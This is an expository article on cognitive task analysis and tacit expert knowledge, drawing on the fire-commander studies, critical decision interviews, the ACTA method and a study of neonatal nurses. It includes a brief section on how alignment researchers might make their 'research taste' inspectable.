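# Cognitive task analysis and the tacit judgment of alignment researchers

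## What is tacit knowledge, and why do experts struggle to state it?

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, most of them interviews, for describing the knowledge, cues and judgments behind skilled work. A cue is any feature of a situation that prompts a judgment or an action, such as the colour of smoke. Researchers mostly use the methods to design training and tools. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes using them to train paediatricians to recognise sepsis and to design an app for colorectal cancer screening. The methods exist because experts often cannot say what they base their judgments on.

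The usual example of tacit knowledge is a house fire described in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). An officer led his crew into a burning house, found flames towards the back and turned a hose on them. The water did not have the effect he expected. He backed off and tried again, and began to notice that the room was very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer put his decision down to a "sixth sense".

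The story has become a little exaggerated in retelling. In *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, a trade magazine article for firefighters, Huder writes that a lieutenant gave the order "without knowing why". In the longer account at the back of the original study, the officer is a captain, and he does give reasons, ten years after the event. He told the interviewers that the fire "didn't react normally" and "the quietness got me". So he could name what he had noticed, but at the time he didn't know it meant there was a fire under the floor, the only thing that would explain both the heat and the quiet. That gap is less mysterious than a sixth sense, and an interviewer has some chance of uncovering it.

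### Polanyi's account

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but does not, or cannot, readily state. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives riding a bicycle as one example. A cyclist who starts to tip stays up by steering into the fall, on a curve whose radius should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance (r ∝ v²/α). Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it does not help anyone stay on.

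Polanyi explains this difficulty by where people direct their attention. When people recognise a face, they attend to the face and rely on its features without attending to them separately. Polanyi calls the awareness of the face "focal" and the awareness of the features "subsidiary". Someone asked which features they used must therefore describe things they did not separately attend to. Attending to such details can even spoil a performance. For example, a pianist who concentrates on their fingers may seize up. Polanyi also notes that people can observe some clues directly, such as an object in the corner of the eye, but not others, such as the eye-muscle contractions that help them judge distance.

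Polanyi supported this with an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when asked. Another psychologist disputed the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960.

Polanyi mainly wanted to explain science. He held that scientists do not arrive at good research ideas by following rules, and that a scientist's hunch about where to look is the same kind of act as seeing a shape, only harder. He argued for this mostly by analogy with perception. The analogy makes it plausible that choosing a research problem is a tacit skill, but it doesn't establish how much of that skill scientists would be unable to describe if someone questioned them carefully.

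### Unasked, automatic, or without words

Some knowledge goes unsaid because nobody has asked for it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins calls this knowledge tacit "for no deep reason". The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. One of the fire commanders sent a hose crew in through the front of a burning house, which looks like standard procedure. The interviewers asked about going round the back and breaking the windows, which might have been quicker. The commander said that would have driven the fire further into the house, when the aim was to push it out. The commander also gave exceptions, such as an empty house or a building not worth saving. The commander could explain all of this, but it had never come up.

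Other knowledge has become automatic. Polanyi imagines someone who learns a driving manual by heart and then learns to drive, until they can drive with hardly a thought of the text. Fire commanders who had to estimate how long a decision took often said something like "I just did it automatically, based on experience." *Determining automated skills* (Seamster, Redding and Kaempf, 1997) treats such skills as a separate type that needs its own analysis. An expert may once have been able to explain the skill, but if asked now could easily repeat the manual, even though the way they perform the skill may have changed a great deal since they learned it.

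Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander went up to check a report that part of the roof felt spongy, agreed that it did, and ordered his men off it. "There is no way to describe what a spongy roof feels like," Klein and colleagues write, and to an inexperienced firefighter every roof can feel spongy. But the commander could say that the roof was spongy and that he took this to mean there was a large fire directly underneath. An interview can record the cue and what the expert concluded from it, even if people can learn to feel the difference only by walking on roofs.

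Polanyi and Collins disagree about how much belongs in this last group. Polanyi held that a student who learns to identify rocks or diseases acquires something that no words or pictures can convey. Collins complains that Polanyi "always has to mystify things", and thinks that bodily skills such as cycling could in principle be spelled out. But he sees no present way to spell out what people absorb from living among others who share a practice. On his view, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Research taste looks more like that judgment than like a bodily skill.

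In practice the different sorts of tacit knowledge come mixed together, and they feel the same to a learner. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating. Groups outside Moscow failed for about twenty years. A team at Glasgow University succeeded in the summer of 1999, after a Moscow experimenter had twice spent about a week working on their apparatus. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Some of what the team learned on those visits was surely detail that no journal had room for, and some was habit that neither side knew was important.

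### From expert systems to cognitive task analysis

The people who built expert systems ran into this as an engineering problem. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, typically as facts and if-then rules, and draws conclusions from it. To get that knowledge, the builders asked specialists for their rules. Specialists can usually state some, but these leave out the judgment needed to apply them. For example, "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is correct but useless, because the skill lies in knowing when a roof is about to collapse.

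Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argue that catalogues of facts, rules and procedures can't capture expertise, much as phonetics, syntax and vocabulary don't add up to fluency in a language. They add that expertise often shows only on rare problems at the edges of a field, which textbooks don't cover, so questions about routine work won't reveal it. The foreword to their report criticizes the usual techniques as attempts to force the expert's description into whatever format the software already used. D'Agapeyeff, who worked at a company that built expert systems, took a more mixed view in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, suggesting that getting the knowledge out could be simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. That seems right, and it fits the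 mixture described above.

Task analysis was by then an old discipline that had developed with industrialisation. Seamster and colleagues describe its traditional form, in which the analyst splits a job into tasks and activities, then works out which skills each one needs. This suits work that an observer can watch, but as machines took over more of the physical work, people were left with the mental parts. According to Hoffman and Militello, researchers in many laboratories independently began doing what they called cognitive task analysis around 1980. They also point out that the older analysts had never ignored mental events.

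Naturalistic decision research, a related field, took shape at a 1989 conference in Dayton, Ohio. It studies how experienced people make decisions in real working conditions rather than in laboratory tasks. Its best-known early result is the fire commander study.

### The fire commander study

Klein's research company carried out the study between April and October 1985 for the US Army, which wanted to know how people decide under extreme time pressure, as fire commanders regularly do. The researchers interviewed 26 officers, most of them chiefs, who had an average of 23 years' experience and a minimum of 12. Each officer described at least one real incident that had been difficult to command. The interviews used an early version of what became the critical decision method, in which the interviewer goes over one difficult case several times with set questions. They produced 32 incident accounts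 and 156 decision points, which are moments when the officer could reasonably have acted differently.

Klein and colleagues found that the commanders compared options at fewer than 12% of the 156 decision points (the study's text counts 16 such cases and its tables 18). At 127 of them, or just over 80%, the commanders recognised the situation as typical of a kind they knew and did what one does in such situations. The researchers had expected them to compare just two options, because they would be too rushed to weigh up many, and had thought even this a radical hypothesis. The commanders made about 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and many did not feel that they had been making decisions.

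These figures need care because the officers rarely saw alternatives, so the interviewers often had to find them, sometimes by asking what a foolish novice might have done and sometimes by suggesting options themselves. The total of 156 includes every moment for which they could find a second option. By the study's own count, more than one option came up at only 28 points, and the commander compared options at 16 of those. The study therefore mostly found that experienced commanders seldom see a choice, though when they do, they compare options more often than not. The team also did not formally check whether two people would code the same interview alike, and it presented the results as a source of hypotheses, not as firm proof.

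There are still reasons to believe the broad pattern. The officers had picked hard cases, which should have made them deliberate more than usual. The interviewers looked first for rules and calculated choices, and turned to other descriptions only when they could not get those.

One incident went differently. An oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station in midwinter, and companies from six small towns responded. The officers were experienced firefighters but had never seen a fire like it, and they went back to deliberating, largely in groups. They argued over options for two days and took a third off just to plan. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said. Outside consultants who knew such fires quickly saw what was needed. This single fire supplied 8 of the 18 comparisons in the tables.

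### The recognition-primed decision model

From these interviews Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model. A recognition-primed decision is one in which a person recognises a situation as typical and acts on the first workable option, without comparing alternatives. It begins with the cues at the scene, the commander's goals and an understanding of what is causing what. Together these match a prototype, a general pattern that the commander has formed from many similar fires. (The interviewers also asked whether the memory of one particular incident had guided a decision, and found only three examples. In none of them did the commander use one fire as a model for another. The memory drew attention to a single feature of the scene, such as a billboard that might fall.)

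The prototype comes with expectations about what should happen next, which let a commander notice when the match is wrong, as the captain did when water failed to cool the room. It also comes with a queue of possible actions, the most typical first. The commander takes the first action and, if there is time, checks it by imagining the crew carrying it out. If it works in imagination, the crew does it. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it fails, the commander moves to the next action in the queue.

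A rescue from a highway overpass shows the sequence. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the metal supports of a sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but rejected it when he imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. Next he thought of a standard strap, which had the same problem, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind with a single buckle, and he called for one. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options with each other.

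The belt was too big. The woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better. The model describes how experienced people quickly find a workable option, but it doesn't imply that the option is the best one or that their judgment is right.

If someone asks this commander why he chose the belt over the rope, he has no comparison to report, because he never considered the rope. But the question implies that he made one, and a cooperative person can easily come up with a sensible reason on the spot and believe it. Klein and colleagues say they asked officers what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at the moment they acted, and never simply why they had acted. They did ask about other options, and the officers insisted that they had not considered any. So people can avoid inventing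 reasons, at least when the interviewer leaves them room to, and a form with a box marked "reasons for choosing this option" leaves them less room.

### Taste in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. Its researchers have more possible projects than time, and they use the term "research taste" for the judgment by which they pick promising problems and drop poor ones. An impact justification, also called a theory of impact, is a written argument for how a piece of research would lead to a good outcome. If a researcher recognised a problem as promising in roughly the way a commander recognises a fire, then the justification is constructed afterwards, and it may be sound without describing how the researcher made the choice. Whether researchers do choose this way is an open question, since they have weeks to decide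 and a commander has seconds. A researcher could instead make the judgment itself inspectable by recording it in a form that another person can examine, question and test against later choices. For example, a colleague could check "I drop a project if the effect disappears in a second model" against the researcher's next ten projects, whereas "It seemed promising" is too vague to check.

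## How is a critical decision interview carried out?

A critical decision interview usually lasts about two hours and goes through a single case several times. The expert first tells the story in their own way, then works with the interviewer to put the events in order. Next, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed and wanted at each important moment, and finally what might have gone differently. Harenčárová calls these four steps "sweeps" in *Structured Analysis of Critical Decision Method Data*. In 1988, when the method was new, Klein and MacGregor described much the same steps in a looser order. They add that they have varied the method between settings because experts differ in how much time they can give and sponsors differ in what they want to know.

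The repetition matters because a story leaves out most of what the interviewer wants to know. A commander who says "so I pulled everyone out" has described only his action. He probably won't mention the heat or the quiet unless the interviewer takes him back to that moment and asks about it.

### Flanagan's critical incident technique

The method descends from the critical incident technique, which the American psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954 as a way of analysing jobs. An analyst using the technique collects accounts of what people did on particular occasions, rather than asking what a job requires in general. In *Best Ways to Adapt and Apply the Critical Incident Technique*, Anderson, Dunleavy and colleagues shorten Flanagan's definition to a set of procedures for collecting observations of behaviour that help to solve problems.

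If a nurse rings a doctor at three in the morning and the patient survives, Flanagan's technique records that she rang and that it helped, but it may not show what she saw in the patient that made her ring. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes its method as a variant of Flanagan's with extra probes, which are prepared questions about how experts tell similar things apart, what they regard as typical and which cues they rely on. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) recommends Flanagan's technique for researchers who mainly want to describe a task, because a critical decision interview uses the incident only as a setting for questions about thinking.

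In practice people have blurred the two methods, so you can't reliably tell from the name a study uses what its interviewers asked. For example, the steps in AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US agency for healthcare research, include picking a challenging incident, interviewing the main decision-maker and building a timeline, and Klein's interviewers do all three.

A critical decision interview relies on what experts remember, and several of the steps below are meant to limit the resulting errors. Having experts think aloud while they work avoids this problem and lets a researcher give everyone the same task. But researchers can't schedule a difficult fire, and a commander in the middle of one won't stop to narrate it. Thinking aloud also works poorly on familiar problems, which people solve too automatically to have much to report, and on wholly new ones, where the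 expert is a novice like anyone else. Klein and MacGregor accept the reliance on memory so that they can study cases in between, where "expertise is stretched far enough to become visible".

### Reading up first

The interviewer first reads the field's manuals, textbooks and case records. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, recalls a study of aerial photograph interpreters in which asking experts what limestone is would have wasted their time. Reading also helps the interviewer notice when an expert departs from the textbook, which is often the most interesting moment in the interview.

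The documents won't contain everything. One weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. A standard operating procedure wouldn't include that method. Hoffman suggests that researchers who plan to check their interview findings against the official procedures might put off reading those procedures, so that the check is fair.

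He also offers a short warm-up called the recent case walkthrough, in which the expert describes their latest problem and the interviewer builds a quick timeline. The interviewer learns the vocabulary, and the two get used to each other before they attempt a hard case.

### Whom to count as an expert

Picking the wrong participants can spoil a study, and the easy criteria for choosing them are not very good. Klein and MacGregor point out that organisations tend to equate expertise with rank or years of service, and that people can reach high rank through politics. The best people may be too busy to take part, and those who dislike talking may refuse, so a study that takes whoever is willing will lean towards articulate people with time to spare.

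They propose ranking people by what they can take into account. On this definition, one person is more expert than another if they know every causal factor the other knows and further ones, or know when the usual factors stop working as expected. The definition is sensible but hard to use for recruiting, because a researcher would need to interview people thoroughly to find out who meets it.

To gauge expertise, Hoffman recommends combining performance records, where they exist, with an interview about the person's career and the opinions of colleagues. In the interview, the researcher estimates hours of practice, job by job. One common threshold is ten years of full-time work, which is 16,000 hours at 40 hours a week and 40 weeks a year. Another, from research on chess, is 10,000 hours. Hoffman suggests halving people's own estimates, because the time-and-motion researcher Gilbreth found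 in the 1910s that people spend only about half their time on the job doing the work itself. These thresholds are better at separating beginners from everyone else than at separating good practitioners from excellent ones. The most senior forecasters in Hoffman's weather project had logged between 40,000 and 50,000 hours. People can also spend many years doing a narrow range of work, so Hoffman records the range of their experience as well as its length.

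Hoffman collects colleagues' opinions with a sociogram, a questionnaire about how the people in a group regard or consult one another. In the simplest version, each person ticks the names of the colleagues they go to for information. In longer versions, they rate each colleague's knowledge, accuracy and ability against their own on a seven-point scale, or sort name cards into ranks taken from the craft guilds. A "journeyman" can do a day's work unsupervised, an "expert" can also handle rare and difficult cases, and a "master" sets the standards for everyone else.

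There is some evidence that peer nomination picks up something that seniority misses. Hoffman cites a study of one organisation in which people with longer service were approached for information more often, but the person approached most was not the longest-serving. Colleagues may also go to someone because that person is friendly or sits nearby. Klein and MacGregor doubt that social rankings reveal much about the knowledge people show on real problems, partly because experts may avoid disagreeing with each other in public. That worry is most serious where results are slow or ambiguous, unlike in firefighting, where a department can at least see what burned down.

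Asking people to rate their colleagues can also cause trouble. Hoffman recommends keeping the researcher who runs the session from knowing which colleague the participant is rating. He says the full exercise gets tedious with more than about seven people, and suggests giving each participant only some of the names, as long as at least two people rate each colleague.

### Choosing the case

In their guide for interviewing fire commanders, Klein and MacGregor tell the interviewer to use the most recent incident that challenged the officer, unless the team has already picked one. The case should be one in which someone with less experience might well have failed, because in an easy case the officer may only have followed procedure. Cases that include mistakes are welcome. The interviewer notes why the case was chosen, using tick boxes that include "high risk" and "disappointment". Harenčárová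 adds that the interviewee should have been the main decision-maker, because otherwise they can only guess at someone else's thinking.

People who choose freely pick vivid cases, which may be unlike the rest of their work. Asking for the most recent hard case removes some of that choice. Klein and MacGregor usually look for something from the past three months, though they found that officers still remembered critical incidents clearly a year or more later, having thought about and discussed them since. However, a commander who has told a story many times will tell it fluently, but he may be partly remembering earlier tellings rather than the fire itself.

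### The first telling

The expert now tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts, if at all, only to clear up a detail. Klein and MacGregor found that this made the interviewer "a listener (rather than an interrogator)" and that officers cooperated more as a result.

It also protects the account from the interviewer's assumptions. Klein and MacGregor cite research showing that people who are given a ready-made structure to help them remember the parts of a problem are bad at judging whether it is complete, and may think it more complete than it is. An interviewer who began with headings such as "equipment" and "weather" would probably get good answers about both, and neither person would notice what was missing.

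Harenčárová describes a further step, in which the researcher tells the story back to the expert, staying as close as possible to the expert's own words. The expert interrupts to correct or add to it. This catches misunderstandings before the researcher builds an hour of questions on them.

### The timeline and its decision points

The interviewer and the expert then draw a timeline of what the expert learned, decided and did, with rough durations. If the officer can't give clock times, the order of events and the gaps between them are enough, and the interviewer may be able to check some of these against the fire department's report. Klein and MacGregor nearly always have the expert draw a map as well. They cite research on police interviews of eyewitnesses to support the idea that returning to the same events from a different angle helps people remember more.

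The timeline is also the main defence against hindsight. A commander who now knows that the fire was in the basement can easily slip that knowledge into his account of the first five minutes. Interviewers therefore note when each piece of information reached him and mark anything he did not know at the time.

Next they look for decision points, including those where the expert saw only one option. What counts as a decision is often unclear. Harenčárová assumes that a decision comes before every action, which would make nearly everything a decision, so in her study she used the label only for important choices and for decisions that did not lead straight to an action. Another analyst could define decisions differently and find a different number in the same interview, so any percentage of decisions that a study reports depends on the definition it used.

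### The deepening pass

The interviewer now returns to each decision point in turn and asks the probe questions. The questions below are adapted from Klein and MacGregor's guide and their list of probe types.

| Probe | Sample question | What the interviewer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What could you see, hear or smell at that moment? | The features that prompted the judgment |
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve just then? | The aim, and whether it had changed |
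| Analogues | Did this remind you of an earlier case? How was it different? | Any past case that shaped what the expert expected or did |
| Options | What else could you have done? | Alternatives, including ones the expert never considered |
| Basis of choice | How did you settle on this? Were you following a rule? | The rule, comparison or sense of typicality behind the action |
| Experience | At what point in your career would you have got this wrong? | The knowledge that the decision needed |
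| Likely novice errors | What might a less experienced officer have done here? | Skills that the expert takes for granted |

The guide also has questions about how sure the officer was of the information, how long the decision took, and how much time pressure there was on a scale from 1 to 4. Interviewers choose questions to suit the field. They asked paramedics a lot about perception, because they needed to know what heart attack victims look like, but hardly asked data analysts about it.

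Cues are among the hardest things to get from an expert, though Klein and MacGregor report more success with slower decisions. The question about novices helps because experts may not realize they are doing anything special until they picture a novice missing the same cue. The answer is still only the expert's guess about how novices behave, so it is worth checking against real novices.

The question about the basis of choice is the least trustworthy, because asking an officer how he selected an option is close to asking him why, which invites him to invent a reason. It is probably safer to ask it after the questions about cues and goals, when he has the scene in mind again, than at the start. Klein and MacGregor mention that applied studies don't need the questions about conscious deliberation, which served mainly to test their theory of decision-making, so an interviewer with limited time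 could drop the basis-of-choice question first.

Klein and MacGregor wrote the decision probes to match the parts of two models, the recognition-primed model and the standard one in which people weigh up options. Because the probes ask about cues, goals and typical situations, experts will talk about those things. If an expert thinks in some third way, it is most likely to come out in the first telling, before the probes begin.

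### The "what if" pass

In the last pass, the interviewer changes something about the case and asks what would have happened. In a study of wildland firefighters, Klein and MacGregor got useful answers by asking what would have happened if the commander had not taken a particular action. A commander who replies that the fire would have crossed the road by noon reveals what he expected and what the action was for, without being asked to justify it.

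Harenčárová also uses this pass to ask about possible errors and differences between experts and novices. It makes sense to leave this pass until last, because by then the interviewer and interviewee have agreed on what happened and are less likely to confuse it with the hypothetical versions.

### A burning tanker

Klein and MacGregor print one complete incident account. During the morning rush hour, a dispatcher reported an accident involving a tractor-trailer. A fire chief on his way there saw a huge column of black smoke rising from a different part of the freeway and drove to it. He found a tanker truck on its side on an access ramp, split open along its length and burning. A second tanker stood about fifty feet away, and people were abandoning their cars and running. The chief had never dealt with a tanker fire before.

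His first reaction was relief because, he explained, a tanker split lengthwise was less likely to explode than one broken in half. He helped bystanders move the injured driver away and asked the driver what was in the truck. It was a full load of jet fuel. About thirty seconds had passed since he arrived. He radioed a correction to the address, called for a rescue unit and a foam unit, and asked the police to stop traffic.

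The nearest hydrant was some way off, and the crews would have no water from it for about fifteen minutes. The flames were burning straight up and were unlikely to spread much, but the truck's own fuel tanks might explode. The chief had the crews use the water they had brought to set up protective streams, and would not let anyone advance until these were running. He sent a driver down the ramp to look for people in the abandoned cars. Two foam units arrived, one at each end of the tanker. He had them aim their streams at acute angles to each other, and felt he more or less had the fire under control. Then a storm sewer exploded behind him because burning fuel had got into the drains. He decided this was too much for one person to command, so he called another alarm, put the next chief to arrive in charge of the sewers, and stayed with the tanker himself.

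To turn an account like this into something that other people can use, an analyst first lists the cues with what the expert took each one to mean. This list is the critical cue inventory. Klein and MacGregor do not print one for the tanker fire, but applying their format gives something like this:

| Cue | What the chief took it to mean | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Black smoke away from the reported address | The fire is somewhere else | Drove to the smoke, then corrected the address |
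| Tank split along its length | An explosion is less likely than it might have been | Went to help move the driver |
| Driver reports a full load of jet fuel | Water alone will not be enough (inferred) | Called for foam |
| Flames burning straight up | The fire is intense but not spreading much | Set up protective streams before any advance |
| Storm sewer explodes | Burning fuel is in the drains | Called another alarm and divided the command |

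The second row is the best argument for the method. Most people looking at a burning tanker would not think to check how the metal had torn, and the instruction "assess the risk of explosion" in a training manual would not lead them to. The row also shows why one telling isn't enough. The account doesn't include the reason a lengthwise split is safer, which a trainer would need to know, so an interviewer who heard the chief mention the split should stop and ask.

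The situation assessment record instead shows how the expert's understanding changed. The analyst writes down the initial cues and goals and the decisions that followed from them, then adds an entry each time new information changed that understanding. In an "elaboration" the goals become more specific, and in a "shift" the expert replaces the old goals with new ones.

| Entry | Cues | Goals | Decisions |
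|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | Smoke, overturned tanker, lengthwise split, second tanker nearby, people fleeing | Find the fire and get people away from it | Drive to the smoke; help move the driver |
| Elaboration | Full load of jet fuel, flames going straight up, hydrant far away | Protect the crews, then put the fire out with foam | Call for foam; hold the crews back; check the cars |
| Shift | Storm sewer explodes | Deal with the drains as well as the tanker | Call another alarm; hand the sewers to another chief |

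Most of the goals in this table are inferred because the chief rarely stated them. The last entry is also debatable. His understanding of the fire changed completely in a moment, which suggests a shift, but he kept his old goal and added another, so by the strict definitions it isn't one. Two careful people could label it differently, even for a fairly simple fire like this one.

The analysts wrote the account themselves from notes and tapes. It is a smooth narrative with only a couple of the chief's own phrases, and readers can't tell what he volunteered from what he added under questioning. Keeping the transcript along with the finished account gives others a record they can inspect.

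### Coding the transcripts

A two-hour interview often produces 20 to 30 pages of transcript that repeatedly cover the same few minutes of action. In *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, Wong (2003) complains that the two main publications on the method give too little guidance on analyzing such transcripts. He offers emergent themes analysis, in which the analyst works out the categories from the interviews. His more structured approach suits researchers who know in advance what they are looking for, and Harenčárová demonstrates it on a paramedic's account of an old man choking in a retirement home.

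Harenčárová first charts the information, actions and decisions in order, and then writes a one-page summary that links them. She uses the chart, summary and transcript to fill in a table with columns for the cues, the paramedic's reading of the situation, the action, the reason for it and the goal. For example, the dispatcher told the crew that the man was turning blue, so they took in the resuscitation kit but not the transport equipment, which would have slowed them down. Later, when the patient was breathing again, they drove him to hospital without waiting for a doctor, because the doctor would have needed at least ten minutes to reach them and they could get him to the hospital in the same time. Harenčárová leaves several cells blank, which seems better than filling them with guesses.

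She waits until then to pick out the items of interest and compare them across cases. Her larger study examined how nine paramedics coped with uncertainty, so the codes were types of uncertainty and ways of handling it. She and an assistant coded one interview together to settle what the categories meant, coded the others separately, and then discussed their disagreements.

Klein and MacGregor code each decision point on questions closer to their theory. They record whether the commander considered options one at a time or together, and whether he pictured the action before ordering it. They also record whether the option was a standard one from training, a typical one that any competent officer would have seen, or one he invented on the spot. The analyst has to decide what kind of thinking the officer's recollection describes, and Klein and MacGregor call this analysis "largely inferential".

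Sometimes the stories are more useful than the codes. Klein and MacGregor gave a sponsor short case studies of data analysts at work to help it decide whether to build an expert system to do the same job. The sponsor abandoned the project after reading them.

### What an interview costs

The interview takes only an hour and a half to two hours of the expert's time, and many experts enjoy it. Klein and MacGregor found that people in a new field were often suspicious at first but soon became curious and then proud, and some they had not planned to interview volunteered. They attribute this partly to letting experts tell the stories they are proudest of, which helps with recruitment but is less useful for learning about failures.

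The analysts spend much more time. Hoffman advises sending interviewers in pairs, each taking separate notes, until they have had enough practice in the field. He also tells researchers to think twice about recording, because transcribing and coding take so long. Software has since made transcription much faster, which removes much of the case against recording, but people still have to do most of the analysis. Each case takes roughly three to four working days: two hours for two interviewers, a day to write up the timeline and the account, and about a day for each of two coders. A study the size of the fire commander project, with 32 incidents, would need around a hundred days or more.

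### The shorter version

Few organisations will pay for that. In the 1990s the US Navy funded a cheaper alternative for the people who design its training courses. Militello, Hutton and colleagues began by interviewing ten course designers and instructors, who said any new tool would have to be quick (*Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, 1997). The resulting method, ACTA, consists of three short interviews and a table.

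The first interview produces a task diagram. The expert breaks the job into three to six steps and marks the ones that need real expertise. The limit of six is meant to keep the expert from listing every step, which could take hours. The later interviews deal only with the marked steps.

In the knowledge audit, the interviewer works through a list of skills that research has found in experts and asks for a real example of each. The skills include predicting what will happen next, noticing what others miss, improvising, and knowing when not to believe the equipment. One question is "Are there tricks of the trade that you use?" Another asks the expert to imagine watching novices, and then, "how would you know that they don't have the big picture?" In Hoffman's later version, the interviewer asks about the big picture more directly, with "What are the major elements you have to know and keep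 track of?" After each example, the interviewer asks what cues or strategies the expert used and why a novice would find this hard.

When interviewed about search and rescue, for example, a fire commander said that both searchers in a dark, smoke-filled building should stop, hold their breath and listen. Beginners often don't, and may mistake the sound of their own breathing through the mask for a victim.

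In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario, which can be as simple as a page of text. They list the main events and decisions, and for each one explain what they think is going on, what they would do, which cues matter and where a novice would go wrong. One commander, given a scenario about a building fire on a freezing night, listed signs that the structure might collapse, including cracking walls, groaning floors and metal girders that click and pop. Unlike the full method, in which every expert brings a different case, the simulation interview lets several experts respond to the same one, so an analyst can see directly where they disagree. It does require a good scenario, and Militello and colleagues recommend borrowing an existing training exercise, because writing a new one would probably require a cognitive task analysis first.

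Finally, the analyst combines all the experts' answers in a cognitive demands table. Each row covers one difficult part of the job, such as listening for victims, and the columns list why it is difficult, what mistakes people make, and which cues and strategies experts use.

The shorter version saves time in training and analysis, but it doesn't save the expert much. When Militello and colleagues tried it with graduate students, they scheduled three hours for each interview session. The students had no background in this kind of work and learned the techniques in a six-hour workshop after a two-hour introduction. Each then had four hours to turn two interviews into a table, a set of learning objectives and some revisions to a training manual.

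The knowledge audit mainly loses the sequence of events. Militello and colleagues accept that its examples lack the "extensive detail and sense of dynamics" of a full incident account. In an audit, the chief at the tanker fire might well have mentioned checking how the tank had split. He would have been less likely to describe how he came to feel in control and then discovered, because of the sewer, that he wasn't. The audit's questions are also more leading. The interviewer begins many of them by stating that experts can do something, such as spot trouble early, and then asks for an example, so few people will say that they don't do it.

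Some of the Navy's instructors had objected to writing these skills down. They believed that sailors learn them on the ship, and feared that the result would be a list of procedures that left out what mattered. A full incident account addresses that worry fairly well because it records the procedure together with the situation that called for it, while a four-column table is closer to the list they feared.

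## What have these interviews uncovered, and can the findings be reproduced?

Critical decision interviews have uncovered useful detail that textbooks and manuals lack. It is much less clear that a second team would uncover the same detail from the same people. Much of the evidence on both points comes from Klein's company, which developed the methods and was preparing to sell the shorter method, so its favourable conclusions deserve more suspicion than its unfavourable ones.

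### Nurses and a bowel disease

Klein's company carried out at least two studies of nurses in neonatal intensive care, who look after premature and very sick newborns. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a research funding database, the researchers planned to turn interviews with highly proficient nurses into a "Nursing Decision Profile", which experienced and novice nurses would then evaluate. That grant led to Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's 1993 paper on drawing concrete signs out of nurses' intuition. Militello's *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995) applied the same interview method to a single disease.

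The disease is necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of the bowel and often makes a hole in it. It kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it, and their survival depends on catching it early. The early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system, and each is likely to appear at some point in a baby's stay even without the disease.

Militello interviewed 14 neonatal intensive care nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. They had worked in neonatal intensive care for an average of ten years. She also interviewed five nurses with one to three years of experience in it. Each nurse first described a case in which she had suspected the disease and been right. The interviewer then asked for a false alarm and a case the nurse had missed, which guards against hearing only about successes.

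The cases contained 117 moments at which a nurse's view of the baby changed. Militello sorted these into four levels of concern and counted the cues that nurses mentioned at each level. From the counts and the stories she built a framework with three groups of signs:

| Group | Signs | What an experienced nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs in the gut | Growing girth, feed left in the stomach, hidden blood in the stool, visible loops of bowel, vomiting | With one or two of these, begins to suspect the disease and looks for more signs |
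| Signs of infection | Poor circulation, change of colour or activity, more pauses in breathing and slow heartbeats, unstable temperature, the "look" of the baby | If these come with two or more early gut signs, usually tells a doctor or the charge nurse, so that feeding can stop |
| Late signs in the gut | Hard, tender or discoloured abdomen, no bowel sounds, obvious blood in the stool | Calls the doctor immediately |

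The nursing textbooks that Militello compared this with mostly concentrated on the abdomen, and often listed signs without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses looked at the whole baby, and at the third level of concern they most often mentioned an increase in breathing pauses and slow heartbeats (25 of 43 moments). They also read each sign against the baby's history, so when a reading was odd, they checked the chart for a harmless explanation.

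Militello correctly concludes that the interviews elicited knowledge missing from the textbooks, though by her own account the textbooks already included the common signs. The interviews added the order in which signs matter, the combinations that should worry a nurse, and the habit of checking for other explanations. These additions are a smaller discovery than a previously unrecorded sign would be, but they are useful to a new nurse, who would otherwise have a list of symptoms that many patients on the ward seem to have.

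The framework also describes what worries nurses, which may differ from what predicts the disease. Militello's counts cover all 117 moments, including those from false alarms. To find out how well a growing girth predicts the disease, someone would need patient records showing how often it grows in babies who never develop the disease. Militello presented the work as a feasibility test of the method and did not check the framework against outcomes.

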